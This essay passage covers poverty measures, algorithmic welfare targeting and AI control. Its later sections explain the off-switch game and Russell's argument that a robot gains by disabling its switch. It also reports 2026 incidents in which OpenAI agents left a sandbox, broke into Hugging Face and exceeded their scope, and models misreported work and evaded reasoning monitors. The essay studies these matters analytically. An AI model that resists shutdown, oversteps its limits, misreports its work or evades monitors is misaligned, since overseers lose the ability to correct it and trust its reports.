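| Plan B | 5, 5, 8, 9, 12 | 4/5 = 0.8 | (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1)/5 = 0.26 | (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01)/5 = 0.11 |

Plan A halves the poverty headcount, while plan B leaves it unchanged. The squared gap falls by about 5% under plan A and about 41% under plan B. The average gap falls by the same amount under both plans, because $3 removes $3 of shortfall no matter who gets it.

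Bourguignon and Fields (1990) prove in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy* that the pattern is general. The plan that minimises the measure gives the money to the richest of the poor if the exponent is below 1, and to the poorest if it is above 1. If the exponent is exactly 1, every plan that wastes no money on people above the line does equally well.

A computer that minimises one of these measures will find the best plan by that measure, but it cannot tell which measure the donor should have chosen. Someone who favours plan B may think that the worst-off person comes first. Someone who favours plan A may reply that the line marks the cost of an adequate diet, so plan A gives two people enough to eat while plan B gives nobody enough. The exponent, a single character in the program, expresses a moral judgement about how much more the person on $2 matters than the person on $9. With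 an exponent of 0 they count the same, with 1 the poorer person counts eight times as much, and with 2 the poorer person counts 64 times as much.

A policymaker who cares only about the headcount can also have no reason to spend money that could help the poor. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives the example of a policymaker with $1,000 and four poor people to help. Lifting the two least poor to the poverty line costs $400. The other $600 isn't enough to lift either of the remaining two to the line, so spending it on them wouldn't reduce the headcount.

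A more sophisticated index doesn't remove the choice, and it can make the choice harder to see. In 1976 the economist Amartya Sen proposed

S = H × (I + (1 − I) × G)

where H is the headcount, I is the average shortfall among the poor, and G is the Gini coefficient among the poor, a measure of inequality that is 0 when they all have the same income. Since the index takes inequality into account, one might expect it to come out in favour of plan B. In fact plan A scores 0.29 and plan B 0.335, so plan A wins. Plan A takes two people out of the calculation altogether, and the index measures inequality only among those who are still poor.

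Bourguignon and Fields show that the best plan by Sen's index may be to help the richest of the poor, the poorest, or some of each, depending on the incomes and the budget. In one of their examples, the poverty line is $20 and the budget is $10.10. Of the ten poor people, one has $0.10, eight have $10 each, and one has $19.90. The best of the plans they compare spends ten cents on lifting the richest of the ten to the line and the rest on the poorest. Sen derived his index from explicit principles, and a policymaker could agree with every one of them without foreseeing this result.

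All these measures also share the fault that they can fall when a poor person dies. Foster and colleagues quote the economist Ravi Kanbur, who asked whether it is a legitimate decrease in poverty if the poor die faster than everyone else. If the villager on $2 dies, the headcount falls from 0.8 to 0.75, the average gap from 0.32 to 0.2, and the squared gap from 0.188 to 0.075. The death reduces the squared gap more than plan B does.

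To fix this, Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee proposed that when a poor person dies early, the statistician should keep them in the data until the end of a normal lifespan, with the income they would probably have had. Foster and colleagues find the idea attractive but hard to apply, since it requires estimating how many years of life each person lost to poverty and what they would have earned. The fault is an omission, which a bad objective for a trained model can also have, and people could in principle agree on how to fix it. The choice of exponent is different because people disagree about the purpose.

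### Where to draw the line

The measures also need a poverty line. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day. The estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody's circumstances had changed.

The World Bank bases its poverty line on the lines that governments set for their own countries. It converted the national lines of 23 low-income countries into international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. It then took the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it to $3.00.

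Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates that a line raised just enough to keep up with prices would have been $2.38, which would put about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024. The new line puts the figure at 817 million, so the 62-cent difference adds about 277 million people. Recorded poverty rose even though the new data showed the poorest tenth of the world with 16% more purchasing power than the old data had.

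Much of this comes from changes in how interviewers ask questions. Several low-income countries improved their household surveys, found that people consumed more than the older surveys had shown, and raised their national lines to match, which pushed up the international line. Interviewers in India now ask about perishable food over the past seven days instead of thirty, and the country's recorded consumption also rose. The new Indian data were a large part of why the estimate for South Asia fell by 45 million while the estimate for sub-Saharan Africa rose by 111 million.

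The choice of poverty line can reverse a trend. At $3.00 a day, about 1.5 billion people escaped poverty between 1990 and 2022. At $8.30, which the World Bank considers typical of upper-middle-income countries, the number of poor people rose slightly over the same period, from 3.7 to 3.8 billion. The share of people in poverty fell at both lines, since the world's population grew, so the trend also depends on whether one measures the number of poor people or their share of the population. Foster and colleagues cite sub-Saharan Africa between 1981 and 2005, where the poverty rate at the $1.25 line then in use fell from 53.4% to 50.9% while the number of poor people rose from 212 million to 388 million. They observe that economists tend to call this a decrease in poverty, while people who work with the poor may call it an increase.

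The World Bank has kept the same basic method since 1990, and it recommends the international line only for comparing countries and tracking global progress. It considers national lines far more appropriate for designing policy or choosing whom to help. It also kept its target of getting extreme poverty below 3% of the world's population by 2030, though with the revised data it projects 9%. The statistical release would have made the task much harder for a system instructed to meet that target.

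### Finding the poor without knowing their incomes

Bourguignon and Fields assume that policymakers can send any sum to any person, which requires them to know what everybody earns. Governments in poor countries usually don't know this. In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to the people the pandemic had hit hardest, but it had no register of household incomes. For the rural phase of Novissi, the cash programme, Emily Aiken and colleagues trained a model to estimate subscribers' poverty from their mobile phone records. They published their evaluation in *Nature* in 2022.

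The government wanted to reach the people in greatest need, but the model learned to predict an estimate of poverty from calling habits. The estimate came from a phone survey. The interviewers couldn't measure a household's consumption by phone, so they asked simpler questions and used a formula to estimate its poverty from the answers.

Aiken and colleagues measured exclusion errors, in which a programme misses somebody who ought to qualify. The model made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the alternatives the government had considered, which would have selected people by where they lived. It made 9% to 35% more than methods that rely on a full register of households, but that comparison was hypothetical, because Togo had no such register and couldn't have built one during the pandemic.

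A later study by the same group found that phone records, though good enough to rank people by how poor they were, could not detect that some of them had become a little better off. The researchers compared people who had received Novissi payments with people whom a lottery had left out. In a follow-up survey, recipients reported better food security, better mental health and a higher opinion of their economic position, but the improvement did not appear when the researchers estimated the effect from phone data. Anyone who had used the phone-based estimate to judge the programme's success would have concluded that the payments had no effect.

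People can also adapt to a scoring rule. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how they used their phones, and the participants changed their habits to earn more. The researchers also showed that a designer who anticipates such changes can build a rule that works better despite them, which partly corrects this weakness.

Jordan's cash programme, Takaful, which the World Bank helped to finance, uses a more conventional score. *Automated Neglect*, a 2023 Human Rights Watch report, describes a formula that ranks families using 57 weighted indicators of their social and economic position. The government had not published the weights. Owning a car or using a lot of electricity can count against a family. But Human Rights Watch interviewed people who had a car and could not always afford fuel, and an old refrigerator may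 use more electricity than a new one in a richer household. Each indicator is reasonable on average but wrong about some families, who can't easily contest a formula they haven't seen.

Besides objecting to the errors, Human Rights Watch wants governments to move towards universal benefits, which go to everybody in a broad group, such as children or the elderly, regardless of need. The usual reply is that a limited budget does more good if it goes only to the poor. The village example partly supports both views. If the donor divides the $3 equally among all five villagers, each gets 60 cents, and the average gap is 0.272, slightly worse than under either plan. The squared gap is 0.152, which is worse than under plan B but better than under plan A. An equal payment also requires no information about anyone's income. Whether targeting beats a universal payment therefore depends on both the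 measure and the accuracy of the targeting.

### Indiana's divided caseworker

Togo and Jordan had to estimate something they couldn't observe, but Indiana's system failed at the more basic task of applying existing rules to people who had sent in their documents. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract, worth about $1.3 billion, for a group of companies led by IBM to modernise its welfare offices. Until then, a caseworker had usually handled a family's application from beginning to end. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone and sent their papers to a central office, where software split each case into tasks and assigned each one to whichever worker was free.

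This resembles the method Simon recommends, and it ran into a danger he had warned about. He wrote that people who divide a problem into well-structured parts are likely to neglect the connections between them. The final design may then violate a requirement it met at an earlier stage, without the designer noticing. In Indiana, one worker could answer a call promptly and another could close an overdue file correctly, while nobody was responsible for noticing that the document missing from that file had arrived elsewhere in the building.

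Virginia Eubanks tells the story in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). When a document was missing or late, the state could refuse benefits for "failure to cooperate", no matter who had made the mistake. Omega Young lost her benefits because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital with cancer. She died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day. According to Eubanks, the contract treated the call centres' response time as a key performance measure, but not the accuracy of eligibility decisions.

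Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the previous three years. Those figures overstate what can be attributed to the new system, which started in the first counties only in October 2007 and never reached the whole state. A recession began in December 2007 and would have brought in more applications anyway. The individual cases are better evidence of what went wrong, though they don't show how often it happened.

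The state cancelled its contract with IBM in October 2009, and the two sued each other. A trial judge ruled in 2012 that IBM had not committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that IBM had committed one, and the following year a court ordered the company to pay the state $78 million. The trial judge and the Supreme Court both had the contract and years of records. If there were a verifier for poverty relief, the courts would not have needed a decade of litigation to determine whether the system had done what the state paid for.

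The Indiana case involved no trained model, and the state could have avoided some of the harm by requiring accuracy in its contract. The case is therefore only weak evidence that poverty cannot be specified. It better supports the claim that people in charge tend to specify what is easy to count.

### Whether "wicked" is too sweeping

Later writers on public policy have complained that Rittel and Webber's term covers too many problems to explain much. In *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017), John Alford and Brian Head argue that wickedness comes in degrees. They distinguish a problem's complexity from the difficulty of getting the people involved to agree, and a problem can have a lot of one and little of the other. They also think that calling a problem wicked encourages people to judge policies by whether they solve it completely, a standard that hardly any policy could meet. Nick Turnbull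 and Robert Hoppe go further in *Problematizing "Wickedness"* (2019). They reject the sharp division between wicked and tame problems and would replace it with a scale of how structured a problem is, which is close to Simon's proposal.

These criticisms are persuasive for several of the ten properties. Rittel and Webber thought planners could not learn by trial and error, because every attempt leaves lasting traces. That is true of motorways, but a government can pay cash to some villages and not others, compare them a year later, and change the amount, as researchers have done many times.

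In a trial in rural Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) studied grants from the charity GiveDirectly averaging $709, adjusted for local prices. Nine months after the payments began, recipients' monthly household consumption had risen from $158 to $193. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied larger grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 Kenyan households. They found that neighbours who received nothing also benefited and that local prices hardly rose, which counters the worry that cash helps some people at the expense of others. In 2025, Michael Walker and colleagues reported that the same grants had cut infant deaths by nearly half.

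The researchers obtained these results without a definitive formulation of poverty. They picked outcomes that almost everybody cares about, such as food and child survival, and tested whether cash improved them. Simon's strategy of working on well-structured parts succeeded here, which gives a reason to doubt that an AI system needs a complete theory of poverty before it can do any good.

### What the trials leave unspecified

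A trial can determine how a grant affects consumption, but people still have to decide whether consumption is what matters. Baby's First Years, an American trial, gave low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month from the birth of a child. After four years, the researchers found no clear effect on the main measures of the children's development. Someone who thinks of poverty as a lack of money can call the larger payments a success because they gave the mothers more money, while someone who thinks of it as an obstacle to children's development may call them a disappointment. Measuring both outcomes properly did not settle this disagreement, as Rittel and Webber would have expected.

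The survival of the Kenyan infants raises the opposite problem to Kanbur's. If more children in poor households survive, the number of poor people may rise. Foster and colleagues ask whether such a rise, after a successful public health campaign, would be an increase in actual poverty. Almost everyone would say it would not. A computer program that minimised the headcount would still treat the children's survival as a worse outcome, unless someone had specified otherwise.

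A designer must also decide who belongs to the population, such as whether refugees in Jordan count alongside citizens, and how to weigh immediate needs against longer-term ones, since a grant that buys food this month may compete for the same budget as one that pays for a tin roof. None of these decisions is hard to write down once somebody has made it.

Economists have found a way to limit how many such decisions matter. Foster and colleagues describe a test that compares two distributions of income at every possible poverty line up to some maximum. If one distribution never has more people below the line than the other, and sometimes has fewer, then a large class of measures ranks the two in the same order, so people with different values can agree on which is better. Suppose plan C gives the donor's $3 to the villager who already has $12. At every line up to $12, plan A never leaves more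 people in poverty than plan C, and at some lines it leaves fewer. A computer could therefore reject plan C without being told the exponent or the exact line.

The same test doesn't separate plans A and B. Plan A leaves two people below a line of $10 and plan B leaves four, but with a line of $5, plan A leaves one person below it and plan B leaves nobody. More data about the villagers' incomes wouldn't help, so somebody with the authority has to choose, and the villagers on $2 and $9 have opposite interests.

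## When a gap in specification becomes a loss of control

Whoever chooses between plans A and B can look at the village a year later and choose again. Most software can be corrected in the same way. Nearly every program has a specification gap, but people seldom lose control of the program, because users complain and programmers fix the fault. If the makers of the call filter hear that a clinic can't reach its patients, they can add an exception for the clinic. The argument's fifth premise is that mismatches may go uncorrected when AI acts on problems such as poverty. Anyone defending that premise has to explain why this way of correcting faults would stop working.

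Correcting a system requires much less of people than specifying it perfectly, because they don't have to foresee everything that could go wrong. They do have to recognise a bad result, trace it to something they can change, and change it before the damage grows too large. Even in Wiener's warning about the bottle factory, the harm depends on the owner finding out six months late.

### What control requires

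In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writing about loss of control of AI rarely defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does.

Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and replace those that prove mistaken or out of reach. They need a control loop that repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. For the call filter, the sensing consists of complaints and the intervention is an update. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole, so a delivery company needs drivers who try to arrive on time. Finally, the loop needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety,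 which means enough capacity to counter whatever might disturb it. A heating system, for example, needs enough power for a blizzard and a thermostat that measures the temperature often enough to keep the room comfortable.

This definition of control depends on whether people get what they want, whereas the narrower one used so far depends only on whether they can direct and stop the system. On the broader definition, a government can therefore lose control of its poverty relief even when every computer follows instructions. One example from Chin and colleagues is an AI system that wrongly flagged Dutch benefits applicants for fraud. They conclude that people can lose some control to AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

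That conclusion depends heavily on how broad the definition is. In another of their examples, an airline's chatbot offered discounts against company policy. The airline failed to get something it wanted, but it could have switched the chatbot off the same day. A more worrying conclusion requires the control loop to fail, so that people either can't tell that something is wrong or can't act in time.

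### How correction fails

The damage from a fault depends on how fast the system works and how long people take to stop it. Suppose a welfare office decides 500 claims a day, wrongly refuses 2% of them, and audits its decisions every 30 days. It will wrongly refuse 300 claims before the first audit. A system that decides 50,000 claims a day, with the same error rate and audit schedule, will wrongly refuse 30,000. Knight Capital's losses mounted faster than its staff could work out their cause.

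Automatic monitoring shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted a public chatbot when it was supposed to be working offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. People can also slow a system down or try it in one district first, but they then lose some of the benefit of automating.

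Hard search also makes errors in a specification harder to fix. Ordinary software, such as a payroll program, doesn't search for the inputs that trigger its bugs, so users come across them by accident and a patch usually fixes them. A planner that searches for high scores tends to find errors in the score, such as the 100 overrated plans in the earlier illustration. If people ban the plan it picks, 99 remain, and the planner may well pick one of those next. If each bad plan takes a month to notice and ban, removing them all could take more than eight years. A repair that ruled out a whole class of bad plans would make this much faster, but repairs can be too narrow, as when the owner of the Outcome Pump ruled out explosions and got a fall from a window.

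A repair also helps only the people who come after it. An office that has underpaid somebody can send the money later, but Omega Young won her appeal the day after she died. Money only partly makes up for other harms, such as an eviction or a missed year of school. Yampolskiy claims that people will get only one chance to control a superintelligence. In that extreme case, the first failure would leave nobody able to try again.

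Lastly, a system might resist correction. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against attempts to interfere. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise, and will succeed unless somebody switches it off on the way, which has a 5% chance of happening. Disabling the switch raises its expected score from 0.95 to 1. The robot therefore has a reason to resist even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, contrary to what some researchers have replied. This holds only for a machine that plans ahead to raise its score, takes the switch into account and has some means of disabling it, and training doesn't necessarily produce such a machine.

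Resistance can also be harder to notice. Russell says that social media algorithms which maximise clicks learn to manipulate users into becoming more predictable. If so, the algorithms interfere with users' ability to check them, because the recommendations have changed the people who judge them. Russell states this claim more firmly than his evidence allows, since he cites only a magazine article for it. He is more cautious about polarisation, saying only that the effect may contribute to it.

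### A proof and a poverty programme

None of this does much harm when an AI system searches for a proof in Lean. The kernel can check proofs as fast as the system produces them, searching harder is useful if the theorem is stated correctly, a rejected proof has no bad consequences, and a model can't use persuasion to get an invalid proof accepted.

However, the check applies only to the answer. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that should have been completing a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. A system can do damage in the world even while it works on a problem that has a verifier, so the distinction between problems with and without one is less clear than the fourth premise suggests.

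Suppose a government lets an AI system decide each month which families get a cash grant. Haushofer and Shapiro measured the effect of grants on consumption after nine months, and Baby's First Years reported on children's development after four years. The system would have made nine rounds of payments by the time of the first result and 48 by the time of the second. Much like the thermostat that takes one reading a year, it would act many times between measurements.

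When the results do arrive, people who rank plans A and B differently may disagree about whether anything needs repair. The control loop then fails at the decision stage, even if sensing works well.

Some faults in the programme are easy to recognise. If the system refuses a family because it has lost a document, the family can appeal, and everyone will agree that the refusal was a mistake. Chin and colleagues point out that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. For example, the government might correct individual payments promptly and still be unable to tell whether the programme as a whole reduces poverty.

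However, programmes that people run also have slow and disputed results, and governments fought poverty without a verifier long before they had computers. The fair comparison is with a welfare office full of caseworkers, and there AI changes less than the argument suggests. It mainly changes the number of decisions and how similar they are. Caseworkers make different mistakes, and one may notice another's, whereas a single model repeats its mistake in every district. The fifth premise therefore doesn't show that AI would do worse than officials, but it does show that the good record of ordinary software is a poor reason for confidence, because that record depends on errors drawing quick and obvious complaints.

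### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell blames resistance to correction on the fixed objective. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers build a machine that picks whatever actions it expects to achieve its objective, and then they supply the objective. This works on a simulated chessboard. In the real world, he thinks, designers have very little chance of stating the objective completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead:

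1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine can't be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but most of them kept giving it a definite objective. Uncertainty about the objective matters when people can supply evidence about it while the machine is running, for instance by objecting to what the machine is about to do. If the machine can never learn more, the uncertainty makes no difference, because the machine can maximise the average of the possible objectives.

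Russell and others study this problem through assistance games. In the simplest version, a person knows what they want, a robot doesn't, and the robot's job is to get it for them. The robot generally avoids changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them, which would help protect whatever an objective leaves out. For example, an enchanted broom that was unsure how Mickey felt about wet floors would have a reason to check with him before fetching more water.

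### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing mentioned that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would let people do this. In their model, a robot can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or presses the switch. The robot's goal is the best result for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

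Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. Its options are worth, on average:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person knows whether the action is good, and presses the switch only when it is bad. If a coin toss decided whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

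The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Let p be the probability it gives to +10. Let q be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice, whichever value the action has. Deferring is then worth

10p(1 − q) − 20(1 − p)q

The first term comes from good actions that the person allows, and the second from bad actions that the person fails to stop. At p = 0.6, the expression equals 6 − 14q, which is positive when q is less than 3/7, or about 43%.

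| Robot's probability of +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring, if the person never errs | Advantage of deferring over the next-best option | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The robot that is certain acting is worth +10 is the dangerous one. It gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and any chance that the person will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass them. A robot in the top row instead switches itself off when the person's judgement is too poor, because the expected value of acting is negative.

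The paper also gives a general formula. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ²s − |μ|c

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term multiplies the robot's doubt by the quality of the person's judgement, so if either is close to zero, the robot has almost no reason to defer.

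Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 10, the person allows the +10 action 73% of the time and the −20 action only 12% of the time. If p = 0.6, deferring is then worth about 3.4 to the robot, compared with 6 if the person judged perfectly.

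Sometimes a machine should not defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that has to estimate a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, since a robot with p = 0.9 will still bypass a person who errs 20% of the time.

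### What the game takes for granted

The robot's probabilities can be wrong. Suppose the action is good only 60% of the time, the robot believes the figure is 99%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot will act without deferring, because it would defer only to a person who errs less than about 2% of the time. Acting will average −2, while deferring would average 5.3. The designers no longer have to write down the right objective, but they now need the robot to have sensible beliefs about objectives and about the people who correct it, and a specification gap can arise there too.

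Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value for its users, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The game also lasts only one round, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had other sources, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it could, and then deciding for itself. Russell's point about averages also implies that once a robot has learned everything people's behaviour can teach it, its remaining doubts give it no reason to wait for them.

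A deeper assumption is that the robot's goal is to serve the person. This is true by definition in the game, but a trained system would have to learn that goal, and it might not, even with the correct reward. The agent in CoinRun was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right. Russell doesn't claim to have a finished design and describes many research problems as still open.

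The game does clarify the difference between a checkable problem and a disputed one. For a proof, the kernel takes the place of the person at the switch and almost never errs, so even a robot with p = 0.99 does better by deferring. In the poverty programme, the person at the switch doesn't know the action's value either. If the results take four years, an overseer might be wrong nearly half the time, and the robot would then have little reason to defer. Disagreement among overseers about the goal makes this worse. A minister who goes by the headcount would allow plan A, and one who puts the poorest first would stop it, so the robot could infer little from a press of the switch except which minister was in charge.

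The open problems Russell lists include how a machine should make decisions that affect several people and how it should decide for people whose preferences change. Another is how to make sure the machine has no incentive to change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Contracts with gaps

People already delegate work without specifying it fully. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares the gaps in AI objectives to those in employment contracts. Employees fill most of the gaps in their contracts with good sense. For example, a cleaner told to clear the desk doesn't need a written instruction not to throw away the computer.

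In this comparison, an off switch gives people something like an employer's right to stop the work. The other things that make contracts workable are harder to reproduce. An employer can hire someone who already has good sense, but developers have to train an AI system to have it. Courts are slow, as Indiana and IBM found, and a judge could not have ruled on Knight Capital's trading within 45 minutes.

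The comparison favours machines in one respect, because employees have interests of their own that employers have to align with the company's through pay and promotion. The robot in the off-switch game has no interests of its own, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment entirely to the fact that nobody can write a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation. But if training can give a system goals that nobody chose, developers may also face the employer's problem.

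### OpenAI's cancelled model

Most employees also know roughly what they may do without asking. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within such limits. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

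In the terms of the off-switch game, the model acted when it should have deferred. Nobody has shown that it calculates expected values as the game's robot does, so the two may be alike only in behaviour. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for a model's tendency to slacken when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor and worse at staying within scope. Chin and colleagues say more generally that giving a system more freedom to deal with obstacles makes it harder to keep its actions in line with what its owner wants.

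The episode supports the objection that people catch faults and correct them. OpenAI found the problem in its tests before the public had the model, and gave up a release planned for the following weeks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model resisted this decision. But the reports come from OpenAI's own tests and give no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its authority or how serious the cases were.

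Cancelling a release also leaves some of the risk in place. Many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release. It had been running them for training and testing, which is when developers are supposed to find faults.

In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's safety assessment. The new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

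These changes matter more for control than their size might suggest, because they affect how people find out that something is wrong. A user who isn't told about an obstacle has no reason to step in. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Even a developer who is willing to cancel a release needs this information to correct a problem.

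OpenAI has also used a form of control that depends less on what a model reports. After the agent contacted the chatbot in September, the company paused training of its most capable models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That limits the harm a model can do in training even if its goals are wrong, but a model used for real-world work will need some of it back.
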